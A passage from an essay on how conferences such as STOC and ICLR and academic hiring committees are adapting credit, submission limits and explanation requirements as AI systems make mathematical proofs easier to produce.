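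The limit did not keep submissions down. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies, and STOC lists 1,665. The limit restrains the most prolific authors but does nothing about large numbers of new ones. ICLR, the machine learning conference, tried to deal with both in its 2027 rules, which allow 20 papers per author but only one from an author who has never published at a major AI conference.

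Hiring committees could apply a similar limit, considering at most three of a candidate's recent works and testing how well the candidate understands them. A fourth recent paper would then add nothing to an application, so a candidate would do better to spend the time understanding the first three.

Hiring committees have a better reason than journals to care how much of the work a person did. Castellacci and colleagues discuss a comparison with chess, where computer help counts as cheating because the game exists to test unaided reasoning. Science exists to produce knowledge, so on this argument it should not matter how a good result came about. But a hiring committee also tries to predict what someone will do next, so its task is more like judging a chess player. The comparison is imperfect, since the person will presumably have AI in the new job too. The most important abilities may then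 be knowing which problems to give it and noticing when it is wrong.

### Credit for explaining

Several mathematicians want credit to move from producing results to explaining them. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) argues for less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on exposition, refereeing, publication and turning results into standard knowledge. It says a proof that nobody can properly explain should count as incomplete, even after formal verification. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* similarly argues that choosing good questions and helping people understand the answers should earn more credit.

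An economic argument for this follows from the incentive account. When proofs were hard to find, it made sense to reward people for finding them. If AI makes proofs easy to find and leaves mathematicians with thousands that nobody has understood, the same reasoning supports rewarding the people who work through and explain them. The priority rule is badly suited to that work, because a second explanation can help readers who could not follow the first, even if a second proof adds little.

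So far the change is smaller than these proposals suggest. STOC asks authors to explain their own new theorems, so a researcher who brilliantly explained someone else's would have nothing to submit. The conference keeps the videos private, so they help reviewers judge the authors but don't help others learn the material. A test of how well job candidates understand their own recent papers would work the same way. Under both, researchers must be able to explain a result to get credit for it. Neither offers much to the people now trying to make the Riemann proof readable, and the Clay Institute's rules don't provide for them either.

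A recorded talk is also an imperfect test. An author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and reviewers cannot interrupt a video to ask a question. A job interview is better in this respect. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to say whether reviewers will reject strong papers because of weak talks.

Explaining may not remain a human speciality. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help draft his guide, and if such systems learn to write excellent explanations, people will argue over who deserves credit for those too. But nobody can understand something on another person's behalf, so a rule that rewards researchers for what they understand would still make sense if machines wrote both the proof and the textbook. To apply it, a committee would have to talk to the researchers.
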